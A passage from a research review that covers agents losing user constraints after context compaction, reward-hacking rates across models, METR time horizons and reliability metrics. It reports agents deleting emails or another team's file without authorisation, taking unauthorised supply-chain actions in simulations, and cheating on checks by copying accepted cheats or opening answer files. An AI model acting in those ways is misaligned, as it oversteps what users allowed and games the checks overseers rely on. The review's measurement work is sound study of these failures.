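When a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, many harnesses replace the text so far with a model-written summary and continue from that. This is called *compaction*, and it can remove the user's instructions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the rule and in 8% of those where the summary had kept it. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions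 from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions perhaps occurred because some summaries had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and on general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. No agent broke a rule when it had its full history, but after that history was compacted, agents broke rules in 30% of episodes. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for the company rules but only 6 for the safety norms, which models often follow without instruction.

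How often company rules were broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, with 15 episodes in each case. Summary length also had an effect. Chen used tight word limits, and with a looser limit of 300 words the violation rate was 7%.

Further summaries continue to lose constraints. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints.

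About 36% of the rules remained after ten summaries. If every summary had lost surviving rules at the same rate as the first, less than 3% would have remained. The mix of models probably explains much of the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of the user's constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report only 17% on average, but they mostly used smaller open models as summarisers and inserted a single rule into about 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, whereas real users' constraints usually concern the work itself. Salle and colleagues also count descriptions of the product as constraints. Summaries lost 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

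A description of the product often survives in the files the agent has written, but a rule about what not to touch may exist only in the conversation and can be lost when the conversation is compacted. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this loss. The timing of the first compaction made no clear difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Lost rules do not fully explain the cheating in these tests, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary.

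### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail mostly by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones.

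The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder tasks call for more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although average scores were similar.

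This does not show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may run unusually long because the model got into difficulty.

The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, their errors became somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

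Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measure makes that conclusion less secure than it sounds. Take one software test that a model passes in a share *q* of its attempts, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then:

- the total error is 1 − *q*;
- the squared bias is (1 − *q*)²;
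- the variance is *q*(1 − *q*).

Variance divided by error therefore equals *q*, the pass rate. A model that improves from 5% to 50% on a hard test becomes ten times more "incoherent" while making about half as many errors. Some of the rise in incoherence on hard tasks could therefore reflect improvement. This cannot explain the difference in incoherence between long and short attempts at one software task, because their average scores were similar.

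Bias includes consistent failures of skill, such as the office agent's failure with the welcome window, so it also does not necessarily indicate that an agent is pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that cheats in half of its attempts would show high variance, even though it may cheat competently each time. If a cheat passes the software tests, it does not count as an error under this measure.

Finally, measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the experiments left out tasks where the stated objective differs from what people want. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the two. Where a mismatch exists, they expect it to become the main source of error as models improve, because greater capability would remove the other sources but not the flawed objective. Their framework therefore predicts that failures on tasks like the box-moving robot's would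 become more consistent.

### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or *reward hacks*, when it satisfies the check on its work without doing the work as intended. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one of these scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

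| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model attempted each scenario five times, so 0.8% corresponds to about one run in 125. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

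All these agents faced the same scenarios with the same freedom to act, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Autonomy alone therefore does not determine how often an agent departs from intent. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, and rates also differ widely between models from the same developer. But the comparison cannot show which part of training matters, or whether some developers have trained their models specifically against this sort of test. It also cannot show how more autonomy would change these rates, because every model had the same amount.

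Cheating rates count only detected cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

How often agents cheat also depends on what they have seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents with no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. A model tested alone may therefore look much safer than the same model in a team.

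### Autonomy, training and the tie to intent

One position, in line with the 2016 argument, is that autonomy itself makes a system's behaviour less likely to match its designer's intent, because larger environments and longer runs add opportunities for departures and people catch fewer of them. Better training may lower the rate of departures, but on this view the rate still rises with autonomy.

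The opposing view is that an objective need not list every limit if the model can infer the rest. A new employee does not have to be told not to rename colleagues' accounts, and a model that understands offices should not have to be told either. Two findings support this view: newer models no longer show goal drift under pressure, and the best models have low cheating rates.

Inferring a limit is different from keeping to it, however. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security exercises. Without a rule against cheating, they cheated in 33.0% of attempts. A prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. Most of the cheating thus depended on the limit being unwritten or weakly stated. The remaining 8.5% cannot come from a failure to infer the rule, because the rule was in the prompt. (Four models cheated more often with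 a warning than without one, but each had only 23 attempts per prompt, so a few changed results could produce that.)

Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt, the institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such actions. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two sets of tests differ too much to show whether the line improved between the two versions or behaves well in only one of the settings.

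Models also cannot infer some limits. A capable model can work out that it should not destroy a production database, but not that one company wants its status reports in a particular channel. Chen found large losses for arbitrary company rules and small ones for general norms. The harness largely caused the losses for company rules, however, since violations did not rise when Chen put those rules in a part of the input that compaction does not change.

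Both positions can be partly right, because the number of departures in a task depends on how many opportunities the agent has and how often it takes one. Suppose training cuts the rate per opportunity to a fifth, while tasks become ten times longer and offer ten times as many opportunities. The average task then contains twice as many departures, even though the model is less likely to depart at each decision.

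It is still unknown whether the rate per opportunity stays constant as people supervise less. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the run, Salle and colleagues counted successive summaries, and both found that more was lost as the run went on. Gray Swan varied the model and kept autonomy constant. To isolate the effect of supervision, an experiment would have to give the same model the same tasks and vary only how often a person looks at its work.

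## Success rates as tasks get longer

The experiments on drift and self-conditioning lengthened a task or changed what the agent saw. Benchmark researchers instead mostly compare different tasks, some of which take a skilled person two minutes and others a full day. The best-known results come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Each agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

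For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is how long the task takes a human. A more able agent has a higher *a*, and a higher *b* means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the right-hand side equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If *b* is 0.69, the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or a quarter as long.

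In March 2025, the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

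The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and about one hour. The ratio between the two horizons grew from about 4 to about 14 in a year.

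Part of that growth may come from the fitting method. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more robust to changes in method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves rose by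 28–47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts.

### What a horizon leaves out

A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a newly hired contractor than for somebody who knows the code.

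A user also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. METR points out in its note that some jobs are worth automating only if at least 98% of attempts succeed. Doubling the horizon does not double the work an agent can take over either, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Time horizons vary by type of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

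METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this definition, an agent that pays 500 invoices has a short task, and its time horizon is a poor guide to how many it will get wrong.

### Constant or falling hazard

The logistic curve describes how success varies with task length but does not explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its hazard rate would then be constant, and its 50% horizon would be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

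This is the *p*^*n* model with human minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, reasonably close to the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. He took this to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

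The model fit people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their rate at that length was more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

*S*(*t*) is the probability of success at length *t*, *s* sets the scale, and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls with length if *k* is below 1, and rises with length if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model and generally between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, *k* was about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but not a lower *k*.

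With the 50% horizon held fixed, the shape makes this difference:

| Task length | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low *k* is thus good news for very long tasks and bad news for short ones.

Hamilton concluded that agents "get better over time" rather than accumulating errors and getting worse, and that people improve even more. Hamilton also warned that the data were limited and that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in them. Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord put *k* at about 0.6 for most models and accepted that their hazard rates probably fall during a task.

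### The missing 99% horizon

The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven models, and Hamilton's overall comparison slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are almost the same in the middle of the range but differ at the reliable end, where Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a *k* of 0.6, its 99% horizon is about 84 seconds on the Weibull curve, or 28 minutes on a curve that gives a figure twenty times longer. A user could hand over a useful piece of work in the second case and practically nothing in the first, but the existing data do not show which curve is right. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data.

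Measuring a 99% horizon would take a much better benchmark. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. Nearly all of the tasks would have to be free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Ord's and Hamilton's fits seem to contradict the experiments in which errors led to more errors. The running-sum models got worse as a run went on, but in the fits, agents' hazard rates fall.

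As the earlier example of an agent with well-suited and badly suited tasks shows, a pooled hazard can fall even when the risk within each run does not. To see how closely such a mixture can match the fitted curves, suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. On easy tasks its half-life is eight hours, so it has a constant 8.3% risk of failing in each hour of human work. On hard tasks its half-life is one hour, so the risk is a constant 50%.

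| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The last column compares each overall success rate with the rate for tasks one hour shorter. The figure in this column falls from 29% to 9%, because almost all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a *k* of 0.67, close to the values that Hamilton and Ord report for real agents.

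Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves a stronger result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A pooled Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 can come from tasks whose own shape is any value from 0.6 up, if difficulty multiplies the hazard of a whole task and has the same distribution at every length. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising steeply. Self-conditioning could therefore be raising the risk within every run without showing up in the pooled curve.

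On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The variation in difficulty also affects estimates of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation and estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks of average difficulty for their length. For a task picked at random, the estimate was 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. A statistician who works with METR replied with a model that put recent 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures, and suggested that guesses about human times had inflated the variation in Moss's analysis. Because reasonable methods give such different results, an 80% horizon is a rough indication at best.

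### Separating difficulty from rising risk

Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because they hold its difficulty fixed. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on a one-hour task 55% of the time, the same as its success rate on a single two-hour task. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour attempts carry as much risk as one two-hour attempt. If the hazard rises within each task, the two-hour attempt is riskier than the two short ones combined.

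If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon for succeeding on all of four attempts is a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's runs in which the four-attempt horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which suggests a rising hazard, although the same benchmark had seemed to show a falling one.

But this conclusion also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but 573 of 800 long ones. Extending the task from 48 steps to 96 cut gpt-oss-20b's success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage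 points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the loss.

A long task can therefore be harder from the start, which steepens the success curve just as a rising hazard would. Data on final success generally cannot distinguish these two causes, so the *k* of 1.6 might reflect either.

Checking intermediate steps can show whether risk rises during a run. In the same 48-step runs, the rate of success through to the end was 49.5 percentage points below the lowest value possible if the second half had been no riskier than the first. Risk therefore clearly rose during the run for this task, as it did in the running sum. We don't yet know whether it also rises in METR's software tasks, because the evidence there comes from final results.

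### Minutes and steps

Human time may be an uneven measure of difficulty even on average. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian used data from 228 METR tasks and 26 models, and replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve that all the models share. The spline predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

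The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that the suite's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for a model than its 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. It seems more likely that the 30-minute tasks happen to suit models about as well as the 2-minute tasks do than that agents run almost no additional risk between the second minute and the thirtieth, as a survival reading would imply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line beyond the present range either.

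The kind of work changes the relationship too. *Beyond pass@1* used 396 tasks, with 33 in each combination of three domains and four bands of human time. Average success over ten open models was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% up to half an hour, 50.5% up to two hours, and 52.1% beyond that. The domains behaved very differently when the researchers gave partial credit for completed subtasks:

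| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The success rate for document processing hardly declined as tasks got longer, perhaps because tasks that took people longer still needed few steps from the agents. A document job that took a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software work of the same length. The harness also stopped runs at a step limit, which may have cut off some of the longest software tasks.

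The researchers conclude that success falls faster than *p*^*n* predicts, the opposite of Hamilton's result. Much of the disagreement comes from how task length is measured. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, below the predicted 33%, but that prediction treats a long task as four times the length of a short one. The short tasks take people at most 5 minutes, and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. With a typical ratio of 20, the prediction would be 0.4%, and the same 22% would mean that success falls much more slowly than *p*^*n* predicts.

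They attribute the fast decline to errors that cause further errors, and cite runs in which the agent completed no subtasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. That evidence seems to fit Zhao's explanation better. The researchers meant the first subtask to be the easiest, and an agent that fails there has had little chance to compound earlier mistakes, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

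### Work that is hard to score

All these curves depend on software to score each attempt as a success or failure. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, and that models also improved on the hard-to-score tasks.

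Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's measurements. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

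The comparison is indirect because Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from METR runs at 80% success. The companies' tasks may also include some that no model could complete. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 75% of them and so have no 80% horizon. The gap is probably real, given METR's findings on messy work, but its size depends heavily on what each company counted as a task.

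The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would probably have missed many of the faults that Epoch's graders found if asked to review their own work.

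## Reliability over repeated runs and many tasks

A time horizon is based on average success across many tasks. A company that gives an agent a thousand refund requests a week also needs to know whether the agent would handle the same request correctly next time, and how many requests it might get wrong at once. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in both respects.

### Every time or at least once

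*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced *pass^k* to measure reliability over repeated runs. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. *pass^k* is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks, whereas *pass@k* is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Increasing *k* never raises *pass^k* or lowers *pass@k*.

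If an agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, pass^k is the average of *p*ᵢ^*k* over tasks, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. *WRIT* (2026) gives the estimate for a task as the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

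The two agents in the earlier example both succeed 90% of the time, but one has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt and the other always fails on the same tenth of tasks.

| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The second agent is usually easier to manage because the company can have staff handle the tasks the agent fails, such as bookings with more than two passengers, and let the agent do the rest unsupervised.

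This advantage depends on knowing in advance which tenth of tasks the second agent will fail. The first agent is better when results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, as with a program that has good tests. It then succeeds within two attempts 99% of the time, while the second agent fails the same tenth of tasks however often it tries. But retrying a refund doesn't recover money that the first attempt sent to the wrong customer.

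### Twenty attempts at the same task

Real agents fall between these two cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times, in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. In one task, an employee asks to be enrolled in the remaining courses for new staff. The agent has to add only the missing courses and keep the request open until the employee has finished them. Software then checks the database for wrong, missing or extra changes, so an agent gets no credit for only saying that the work is done.

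The last column below divides the all-20 rate by the average, a ratio that *SEATauBench* (2026) uses to measure how well success repeats.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on average success and by 30 points on pass^20. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B comes closer to failing at random. It always failed on about 11% of tasks, always succeeded on about 11%, and had mixed results on the remaining 78%.

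Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between attempts, so the figures don't measure the agent alone. A company would face the same problem, because real customers vary too.

Results on individual tasks can also change a lot between runs while the average barely moves. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), tasks that had passed in the original run scored lower on average when repeated, and tasks that had failed scored higher, so the two changes almost cancelled out. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in the repeats, only 12 passed every time. The measured variation also differed between sets of tests. With Claude Sonnet, the result changed between runs on 25% of tasks in one set, and on 46% in another that used a subset of the same tasks.

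### Princeton's reliability scores

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve metrics in four groups:

- *Consistency* (four metrics) is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
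- *Robustness* (three) is how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the request is worded differently.
- *Predictability* (three) is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* (two) is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

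Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton's page on Google's models and its page on GPT-5.5 give these results:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
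| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

Princeton recently added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two newest Gemini models in the table to the project's website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It does not yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. All the added models are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable. There was more progress on the structured airline tasks, where accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

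The separate metrics are more informative than the total. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% of its accuracy when tools failed but only 69% when the instructions were reworded. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

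Confidence ratings are supposed to help a user decide which tasks to check. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but many still give ratings that don't distinguish failed tasks from completed ones. If Gemini 3.5 Flash completes one airline task and fails another, its confidence is higher for the completed one only about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

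### Whether the scores are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. That is only partly true.

Their outcome consistency score averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the 90% agent that fails at random would score 0.64, and the one that always fails the same tenth of tasks would score 1.

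But an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent in Princeton's results succeeded 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the three best. At that accuracy the score can't fall below 0.55, however the successes are spread over the tasks, whereas at 50% accuracy it can fall to zero. Improving from 13% to 50% can thus make an agent look less consistent. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected one is a little generous, since a task with an even chance of success averages 0.2 over five runs.)

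Predictability is connected to accuracy in a different way, because the overall score measures it only with the Brier score. This is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, 0 or 1. An agent that is always 100% confident has a gap of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its score equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash is close to this, with predictability scores of 0.80 and 0.82 and accuracies of 79.2% and 80.8%. So for an overconfident agent, a third of the reliability score rises more or less automatically with accuracy.

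The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also relies on comparing two different scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, an early-2024 model, to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Reliability started closer to a perfect score, so it had less room to rise. It closed about half of its remaining gap, while accuracy closed about three quarters. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than in a comparison of the raw gains.

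Rabanser and colleagues anticipate a broader objection, that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 90% agents do. This is a good reason to report the metrics separately, though it doesn't make them independent of accuracy.

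The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score. Excluding safety is sensible, but the separate safety score has the same weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. The most severe violation has a weight of 1, so that agent would score 0.99. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Another language model judged the violations, which adds its own errors.

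The tests also had faults. The Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that in many cases agents had looked up copies of the answers online. The researchers have since blocked both routes.

### How many tests a claim needs

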